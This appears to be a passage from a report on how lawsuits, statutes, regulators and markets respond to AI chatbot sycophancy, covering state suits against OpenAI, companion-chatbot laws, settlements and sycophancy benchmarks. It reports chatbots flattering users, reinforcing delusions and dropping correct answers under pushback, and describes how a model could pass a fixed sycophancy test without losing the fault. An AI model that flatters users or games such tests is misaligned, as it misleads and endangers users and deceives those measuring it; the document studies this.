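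Oregon is suing OpenAI, but the orders it seeks are narrower than its accusation. They would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT and its teen version are, and would require it to disclose the harms to children. OpenAI could comply with both without making ChatGPT any less affirming. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state also wants stronger safeguards. The state alleges that the teen version failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Unlike a private plaintiff, the state could sue without pointing to a particular incident, and Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, said that none in the state had prompted the suit.

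OpenAI answered Oregon much as it had answered the other states. As of early December 2026, no state has proved its claims about sycophancy in court.

States have also begun to sue makers of companion chatbots. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection, privacy and child safety laws.

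### What the attorneys general asked for first

On December 9, 2025, ten months before the suits of October 14, state attorneys general (2025) sent a much more precise list of demands about sycophancy to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists signers from 42 states and territories, counting the District of Columbia. Seven of the states that later sued OpenAI were among them.

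The letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or urging impulsive actions. It also blames training that gives too much weight to human feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Much of both the definition and the explanation comes from OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update.

The letter then lists 16 safeguards. Several of them would apply to ordinary conversations with adults:

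- Companies would test models for harmful sycophantic outputs before release and publish the results.
- They would train the people who rate answers to recognize sycophancy.
- They would keep decisions about revenue separate from decisions about model safety, make named executives responsible, and tie employees' performance reviews to safety.
- Independent auditors would examine the models, and outside researchers could publish findings without the company's approval.
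- If a problem emerged after release, the company would log it publicly, describe what it had changed, notify the users it had exposed and recall the product if necessary.

These measures address what went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025 more directly than any of the lawsuits do. The letter's proposals would have required the company to test the update for sycophancy and leave commercial considerations out of the decision to release it. OpenAI had already promised some of this voluntarily, including the tests, but the proposals for outside audits, user notification and executive accountability went well beyond its promises.

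The letter has two serious weaknesses. It does not say how much agreement is too much, so a company could set its own passing score on a test and claim to have complied. It also pairs sycophancy with "delusional" outputs, which it defines as any output that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. Every factual error would meet that definition. A company that had to notify users of each one would send so many notices that people would stop reading them.

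The letter's signers asked the companies to commit to the safeguards by January 16, 2026, and warned that failing to adopt them might violate existing state laws. The letter is not binding, and a court would have to decide whether a company that refused had broken the law. But the letter could help a state prove that the company had been warned, which matters where penalties depend on whether a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair.

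Attorneys general later sought evidence of how OpenAI makes these decisions. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that New York's attorney general served the June 2026 subpoena on the coalition's behalf, and that it also covers OpenAI's advertising and its treatment of minors and older people. The records could let states replace their general accusations about engagement with specific ones.

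### Laws on companion chatbots

A statute can avoid some of these difficulties by stating in advance what a company must do. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed on January 1, 2026. The two laws impose similar duties but are enforced differently.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters | Those that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions such as customer service bots |
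| Users in crisis | The operator must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | The operator must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users to help and publish the details |
| Notice that it is an AI | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person might think it was human |
| Extra duties to minors | None | Disclosure, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |
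| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California's definition probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for company and it remembers what they tell it. New York's definition is narrower, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not ask enough unprompted questions about feelings to qualify.

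Neither law requires a chatbot to be candid. Suppose a lonely woman talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and it tells her that her friends are all jealous of her. The company has complied if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI and the company has a procedure for crises. California's private right to sue covers only injuries that result from a violation of the law, so she couldn't sue over the flattery, though she could if the chatbot had posed as a human and that had injured her.

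An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, including putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety, which is close to the definition of sycophancy.

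Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because he thought its broad restrictions might lead companies to ban minors from their chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since no developer can promise that its model will never validate a child's mistake. A law could instead limit how often a model does so on a standard test, but legislators would have to choose the test and the limit.

As introduced in January 2026, Washington State's House Bill 2225 would bar companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged. Its examples include excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use, an unusually direct attempt to regulate flattery by statute. The bill is easier to apply than a general ban because it requires a purpose, which internal documents could prove. But it covers only minors, and it might exempt praise that training produced unintentionally.

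### Advice that requires a license

States also restrict who may give certain kinds of advice. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and California bars chatbots from using titles or wording that imply they are licensed health professionals.

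These laws can apply to a chatbot that poses as a psychologist, even if it has not injured anyone. They have much less effect on a general assistant like ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not sell it as a therapist, though users may treat it as one. The Illinois law also exempts peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, so companies have a reason to call their products "wellness" tools.

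Arizona is trying to close this gap with its consumer protection law. One count alleges that OpenAI unfairly offers medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". That count would apply to what ChatGPT does, however OpenAI describes it. But friends, books and websites also give such advice without a license, and much of it is useful. If a court responded by making ChatGPT refuse medical questions, users would lose its candid answers as well as its flattering ones.

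The laws on AI therapy mostly regulate who may offer the service. They don't set a standard of honest advice for chatbots or create a license that a regulator could revoke, as a medical board can revoke a doctor's.

### Washington

Federal agencies have asked developers many questions but imposed few duties on them. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, using its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked seven companies about children's safety and how they make money from engagement. The answers could show whether the companies profit from flattery, but the FTC can't use the inquiry itself to order them to change.

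The FTC took a more serious step on October 14, 2026, the day the eight states sued. Zweifel-Keegan, citing Axios, reports that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence of possible violations. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Sycophancy is not among the reported subjects, but the marketing materials could support a claim that a company exaggerated its chatbot's reliability.

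Congress has mainly considered measures to protect children. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act would also help adults, but only those who could show an injury.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to propose a federal law that would override some of them. It did not cancel any state law, since only Congress or a court can do that. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that November 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress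 to oppose another attempt.

The federal law proposed in the executive order would exempt child safety laws. This gives legislators who want a chatbot law to survive another reason to write it for children, since a general rule against chatbots flattering adults would be more vulnerable to the federal law.

The order also required the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The agency proposed a policy statement on this in July 2026. A rule against sycophancy ought to survive this objection because it would make answers more accurate, but a rule requiring gentler answers for distressed users might not.

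Attorneys general enforcing consumer protection laws are less exposed to these efforts, because those laws apply to every business. These officials are also politically hard to dismiss as hostile to business or to the administration, since seven of the eight states that sued on October 14 have Republican attorneys general. Taylor and colleagues wrote on December 4 that attorneys general had not waited for federal AI rules.

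### Europe, China and Canada

The European Union has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

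If a chatbot congratulates a woman on putting all her savings into a friend's restaurant and she loses the money, the loss could count as significant harm, and the praise may have changed her decision. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive. That would be easier to show against a developer that deliberately rewarded flattery to increase use than against one whose model learned it from ordinary training data. A man who spends another year on his novel after similar praise probably falls outside the ban, because his loss is unlikely to be significant enough.

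The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question on which American judges are still divided. It also covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a person whose mental illness worsened after months of talking to a chatbot could seek compensation without a physical injury.

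The directive also makes such claims easier to prove. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Developers also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates, which would matter in a case like the one in April 2025.

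These rules could help European families with claims like the Raines'. But they do not cover purely financial losses, so the woman could not recover her savings under the directive, and a user who was only misled by flattery would have no claim under it either. The rules also do not apply to a product that was already on the market, although a substantial update may bring it under them.

China has proposed more direct control over how chatbots treat ordinary adults. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The rules would bar providers from designing a service to replace social relationships, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene if they found extreme emotions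 or addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A human employee would have to take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide.

Under these rules, a regulator could object to a companion chatbot that was making a healthy adult dependent on it, even if the user had not complained or been injured. Regulators would treat flattery as one cause of dependence, so they would probably permit an occasional undeserved compliment. Compliance would require surveillance, because a company can't assess its users' emotions without analyzing what they confide. The draft also requires services to follow the government's restrictions on political content, so a Chinese chatbot could flatter its users less and still be barred from telling them the truth about some political subjects.

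The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, as several American states have, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

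## What exposure costs and what pleasing users earns

The penalties that states seek from OpenAI could be trivial or ruinous, depending on how a court counts violations. Florida's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A judge might count one for each misleading advertisement, each user or each conversation, and the Florida Attorney General's three main consumer protection counts do not specify a number. Texas also wants financial penalties, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. The newsletter post *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, points out that penalties counted per violation could exceed any consumer class action settlement.

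Florida also seeks disgorgement, an order to give up profits earned through unlawful conduct. Bloomberg Government reports that Kentucky seeks the same from Character.AI. In principle, disgorgement is the remedy best suited to profitable flattery, because it takes away the gain however small each user's injury was. But a court would have to work out how much of a chatbot's income came from flattering people rather than helping them.

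Developers deciding how agreeable to make their models can so far learn little from private lawsuits about how much liability might cost them. Character.AI and Google settled with several families on confidential terms, and OpenAI has not announced a settlement with anyone who says ChatGPT injured them.

### The Meta settlement

The closest precedent for engagement-driven design is Meta's settlement with the states over Facebook and Instagram. The states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta designed both apps to be addictive to children and hid the risks. A federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and the two sides settled in its second week. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta puts it at $18 billion. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem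 de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that, by Meta's account, about $12.7 billion will go to the participating states and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making similar payments.

Spread evenly over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Newsday gives as $201 billion. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the company made a net profit of about $16 billion in its latest quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Meta's shares rose about 1 percent that day. Investors evidently did not think the settlement threatened the business, though they may simply have been relieved that the trial was over.

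The required changes to the apps may matter more than the money, because they reduce use directly. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts and silence notifications at night and during school. Fortune (2026) reports that an independent auditor will check compliance for five years. If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta's payment rises. With this provision, the states partly addressed the common objection that if they sue one company at a time, its users will move to a competitor. Engstrom thinks some of the changes would have been hard to get through legislation.

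New Mexico did not join the settlement. That same month, a court there ordered Meta to pay $1 billion in penalties, according to IAPP, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the multistate deal weaker than his own case. New Mexico's award comes to roughly $500 for each of its about two million residents. California, with about 39 million residents, will receive at most $2.1 billion, or $54 per resident. A state that goes to judgment may win far more per resident than one that settles, but it risks losing at trial or on appeal.

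Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. But the Meta case was about children, and part of it rested on a federal law that protects their data. The states also had testimony from insiders about what Meta's internal studies had found. They have shown no comparable evidence about chatbots that flatter adults, though their subpoena to OpenAI may produce some. Meta's remedies also wouldn't transfer easily, since a time limit would shorten a teenager's conversations with a flattering chatbot without making the chatbot more candid.

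The delay also weakens the deterrent. The states took almost three years to reach a settlement with Meta, which has another ten years to pay. A developer that profits from a design this year might not finish paying a settlement over it until the late 2030s.

### Insurance

A doctor's insurer usually pays malpractice claims, which reduces the effect of a lawsuit on the doctor. AI developers may have less protection. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 registration statement for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes this as a concession that the company may be unable to insure itself adequately. But the warning concerns catastrophes, and insurers might still cover a single wrongful-death claim.

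Some insurers are also limiting ordinary coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions matter most to businesses that build someone else's model into their products, since they may have assumed their existing policy covered this use.

A developer without adequate insurance must pay claims from its own money, which is called self-insurance when the company plans for it. This should make a large developer more careful, just as hospitals that insure themselves have more reason than individual doctors to prevent mistakes. It has less effect on a small companion chatbot company with few assets. If a jury awarded a family $20 million and the company had only $2 million, the company would go bankrupt and the family would never receive most of the award.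 The owners risk only what they have invested, so a $200 million verdict would deter them no more than a $20 million one.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe what might make them lose value, so its filing shows which risks its lawyers consider worth disclosing. In its filing, Anthropic states that regular use of its product could have effects on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" that are "not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company also warns that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense if dangers emerge after release. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the filing also discusses models influencing people at risk of suicide,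 and children who evade Anthropic's age limit and come to rely on Claude too much.

These warnings are weak evidence that the company will behave differently. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Disclosure also protects the company, because shareholders will find it harder to complain later about a danger it disclosed.

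In the same filing, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like using Claude on their own recommend it at work. Two business customers provide about a fifth of the company's revenue. An employer that pays for reliable work has reason to dislike a model that praises faulty code, so selling to businesses gives Anthropic some reason to avoid flattery. But the employees who recommend Claude may like it partly because it was agreeable.

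Developers can face exposure for harshness as well as for flattery. SpaceX's chatbot Grok offers deliberately blunt and irreverent modes, and the company's prospectus warned that these could damage its reputation and attract regulators' attention, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI confidentially filed for its own listing in June 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company will need to disclose the states' investigation in its prospectus. Prospective shareholders will have to weigh that risk against ChatGPT's growth, which had slowed after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

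### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested on Reddit and X within hours, and Sam Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). Some had formed relationships with characters they had created in ChatGPT, and others had spent months adapting their work to the model.

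Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied 1,482 posts on X from the first wave of protest. According to Clubic, she found that posts describing the change as forced or imposed were twice as likely to contain claims about rights, consent or autonomy. So the protest was partly about having no choice, and it does not show that most of these users wanted to be flattered.

OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers said they preferred its conversational style and warmth and needed more time to move their work to a new model. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

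On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. It went ahead with the retirement despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page.

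These users mattered more commercially than the 0.1 percent figure suggests, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. Clubic multiplies that share by 800 million users to get 800,000 people. If each paid $20 a month and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year. Most of them probably did not cancel, but a company could reasonably hesitate to annoy them. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the retirement to low use and better replacements, and does not mention the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

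Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and supporters continued to campaign for it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a supporter's October 7 proposal that OpenAI release the trained model so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest version from the interface on October 23. The remaining versions are due to follow on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

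### Targets for daily use

OpenAI continued to set growth targets after the April 2025 withdrawal. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes this part of the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned of the message from four employees.

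By then the Raines had sued, and OpenAI had tightened ChatGPT's treatment of people in distress. Litigation had not stopped the company from treating a safer model's lack of appeal as an urgent problem. But the target alone does not show that OpenAI meant to reach it through flattery. According to Gizmodo, a memo that leaked in December, after Altman declared a more serious "code red", promised faster and more reliable answers as well as more personalization.

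The Information reported the best evidence that a warmer manner helps attract users. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but had 910 million early the next year. Growth had begun to slow when it released GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered after GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made the model warmer. But they had an interest in saying so, and users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected. No published experiment separates the effect of warmth on growth from the effects of ability and competition. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, though training a model for one can increase the other.

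How much a developer earns from extra use depends on how it charges. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for twice as long pays the same fee and costs more to serve, so OpenAI gains only if she renews as a result. With advertising, each additional conversation is another chance to show an ad. The New Republic reports that OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of ads to the free version, warning that the company might repeat social media's pursuit of engagement.

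### Why reputation can push either way

In April 2025, users mocked ChatGPT for flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company responded almost as quickly in August, when users demanded the return of an agreeable model. Both protests threatened OpenAI's reputation, but only the April protest pushed it to make ChatGPT more candid.

Users rarely complain about praise they believe, but when a model becomes less agreeable, its most devoted users are disappointed immediately and know exactly what they have lost. A developer that responds to the loudest complaints will probably remove the most ridiculous praise and keep the praise that people believe.

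News of lawsuits and deaths can counteract this by reaching parents, employers and investors who have no attachment to the product. But these groups are likely to ask for better protection of children and people in crisis, which a developer can provide while leaving its model just as agreeable toward everyone else.

### A worked comparison

No developer has published how much it earns by making a model more agreeable, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, spread equally over 20 states, and earns $20 a year from each after the cost of running the model. If a more agreeable version raised this income by 5 percent, it would bring in another $100 million a year.

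Now suppose that the agreeable version seriously injures one user in a million each year, or 100 people. One in ten of them wins or settles a lawsuit, for $5 million on average. The expected cost is

100 injured people × 1/10 × $5 million = $50 million a year

The developer is still $50 million ahead. Legal fees would eliminate that gain if, for example, 50 of the injured people sued and each case cost $1 million to defend. The developer would also lose money if a quarter of the injured people received compensation, because damages alone would then reach $125 million.

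But the result depends most on the rate of injury, which nobody knows. At one injury per 10 million users, damages would fall to $5 million and flattery would be very profitable. At one per 100,000, damages would rise to $500 million and the developer would have a strong reason to stop flattering users.

A state's penalty depends on how many violations the court counts. Suppose one of the 20 states sues, asks for $10,000 per violation and has a 20 percent chance of winning. To estimate how many users were affected, the state might use OpenAI's figures from October 2025. According to Observer's *As A.I. Chatbots Trigger Mental Crisis Crises, Tech Giants Scramble for Safeguards* (2025), about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 0.15 percent, appeared to be emotionally attached to it.

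| What counts as a violation | Number in the state | Penalty if the state wins | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 20 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Each emotionally attached user | 7,500 | $75 million | $15 million |
| Each user | 5 million | $50 billion | $10 billion |

The expected penalty exceeds the $100 million gain only if the court counts more than 50,000 violations, or 1 percent of the state's users. The comparison also depends on how many states sue. If all 20 sued and each counted only attached users, the combined expected penalty would be $300 million.

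A penalty of $50 billion is unrealistic, because judges can award less than the maximum and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. A more plausible amount is $1,000 per user, which is what Meta's $18 billion settlement works out to if about 18 million American minors used its apps. At that rate, the expected penalty would still be $1 billion, ten times the gain, if every user in one state counted as affected, but it would fall to $1.5 million if only attached users counted. The expected penalty therefore depends far more on who counts as an affected user than on the amount per violation.

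The gain is uncertain too. If the agreeable version raised income by only 0.5 percent, or $10 million, injury suits would make it unprofitable even at the original estimate of their cost. But a developer can run an A/B test and estimate within weeks how a new version affects use, while it may wait years to learn how much a court will award for the harm.

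## Whether developers have changed their models and products

OpenAI and Character.AI have added many safeguards since April 2025, most of them for teenagers and people in crisis. Independent tests show that newer ChatGPT models reinforce delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. But the leading chatbots all still flatter users in everyday conversations, and a comparison of 54 models found no clear change in this since 2024.

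### The safeguards and what preceded them

| Date | Change | What came before | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2025 | OpenAI promises sycophancy tests before release | Users ridiculed the April update | The company's own failed update |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI introduces break reminders | Press reports of delusional spirals | Helping users control their time. Only the timing suggests a link to the reports. |
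| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls | The Raines sued a week earlier | OpenAI said the work was already under way. Only the timing suggests a link to the suit. |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI announces revised behavior rules on delusions and emotional reliance | The Raine suit and an FTC inquiry | The company's own research with clinicians |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors | Families' suits and the FTC inquiry | Press reports and questions from regulators |
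| Between October 2025 and August 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction | Suits over teenagers' deaths and new state laws | A safer version for minors. Only the timing suggests a link to the suits or laws. |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit and a 42-state subpoena in June | Developmental science and expert advice. Only the timing suggests a link to the suit or subpoena. |

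Character.AI was the most open about outside pressure. It said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, and it set November 25, 2025 as the deadline for ending their access to it.

OpenAI has not credited a lawsuit with any of its changes. It first described its parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), along with a plan to send sensitive conversations to its more careful reasoning models. The company wrote that this work had already begun. That is plausible, since few companies could design such controls in a week, but the suit may still have affected how quickly OpenAI finished them or when it announced them. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the suit had no effect, because plaintiffs could quote any acknowledgment against the company.

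OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) attributes the October changes to work with more than 170 clinicians. Under the revised rules, the model should respect users' real-world relationships, notice indirect signs of suicide risk, and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. The last rule is close to a rule against sycophancy, but it wouldn't stop the model from agreeing with a mentally healthy user who wrongly believes his novel is brilliant. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

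OpenAI introduced break reminders on August 4, 2025, in a post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. That was about three weeks before the Raines sued and almost five months before California began to require such reminders for minors. Levy reports that the company later cited the reminders in its reply to the eight states' suits.

OpenAI was still building its age prediction system in October 2025, according to the company (OpenAI, 2025). The system now assigns users to the teen version of ChatGPT if it estimates they are under 18. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* reports that it also does so when their age is uncertain.

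OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes step-by-step help with homework, hours when parents can block access, and tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex. The teen chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Six weeks later, Florida asked a court to impose a similar rule against implying feelings, covering users of every age. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens As Concerns Over AI Risks Grow* notes that OpenAI launched the product while facing lawsuits over children and preparing to sell shares, but gives no evidence that either led to the launch.

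None of the protections OpenAI announced for ChatGPT for Teens would stop the chatbot from overpraising a 15-year-old's short story. Brendan Bouffard of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the launch a step in the right direction but warned parents against a "false sense of safety", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026). He was unsure whether the measures would do enough about compulsive use and emotional dependence.

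### How researchers measure sycophancy

The simplest tests check whether a model gives up a correct answer. Yang and colleagues used one in which the user objects in four increasingly forceful ways: a plain contradiction, an appeal to authority, an argument and a citation. The score is

correct answers abandoned / correct answers given at first

Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as ones they were unsure of and might have had good reason to reconsider.

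Other tests look at how a model judges the user's conduct. The best known is ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng and other colleagues built largely from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a quarrel. It counts four behaviors:

- Validation, or affirming the user's feelings or conduct.
- Indirectness, or softening criticism and advice.
- Framing, or accepting the user's description of the situation without question.
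- Moral sycophancy, or siding with whoever happens to be asking.

Researchers test for moral sycophancy by giving the model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Researchers count the model as sycophantic if its response to each person clears that person of wrongdoing. This measure is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't require deciding who was at fault.

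A third group of tests uses long conversations with vulnerable users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), another AI model played the user for 20 turns while research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. *DelusionEval* instead replayed real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and compared how different models would have answered each message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a fixed script of 30 messages, one a day, from an isolated and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. Scripts and replays give every model the same messages, but those messages don't change in response to the model's replies. Simulated users do respond, though they may not behave like real people.

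A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy test and badly on another. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of several models on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

### Everyday flattery in current models

Klem and Peters tested four chatbots with ELEPHANT, both through their public websites and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers and most researchers use to reach the same models. The table shows how often the replies were sycophantic across all four behaviors.

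| Model | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because gentle criticism counts as sycophantic even when it is only polite. Three of the four products were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs. This matters for accountability because an earlier review found that 96 percent of sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs, so much of the published research may understate what ordinary users encounter. The websites add hidden instructions and other features that could explain the gap, though Klem and Peters could not tell which ones did. DeepSeek was an exception on moral sycophancy, siding with both parties in 82.3 percent of quarrels through the API but only 43 percent on its website.

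*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested whether flattery is declining by sending 60 standard requests for advice to 54 models from eight companies. Every model offered more reasons for what the user was inclined to do than against it. Among models released since 2024, this imbalance trended slightly upward, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If exposure of the problem had sharply reduced this kind of flattery after April 2025, the trend should have turned down.

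A possible explanation is that developers have already settled near the level of agreement that users like best, so they have little reason to add more. Participants in the same study found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The study did not test a less sycophantic version, so it can't show whether users would react badly to one.

Newer models may only appear less sycophantic. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. In most model families, newer models agreed less often when a user ended a question with "right?" than when she asked it neutrally. But when she said she had settled on the name Willow and then asked whether it was the better choice, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than when asked neutrally, by 24 percentage points on average.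 GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often when the user said she had already chosen.

Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, but the pattern shows how a developer could pass a test without fixing the fault. If it trained its model against leading questions that end in "right?", a test made of such questions would make the model seem fixed even if it still agreed too readily when users phrased things differently. Parikh recommends changing the test's wording with each new release. That would also help a regulator set a limit on sycophancy, since a company could train its model to pass any test that stayed the same.

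### Delusions and long conversations

Newer models have improved. Kirgis and colleagues found that on OpenAI's website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-4o. They counted sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions as harmful behavior. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

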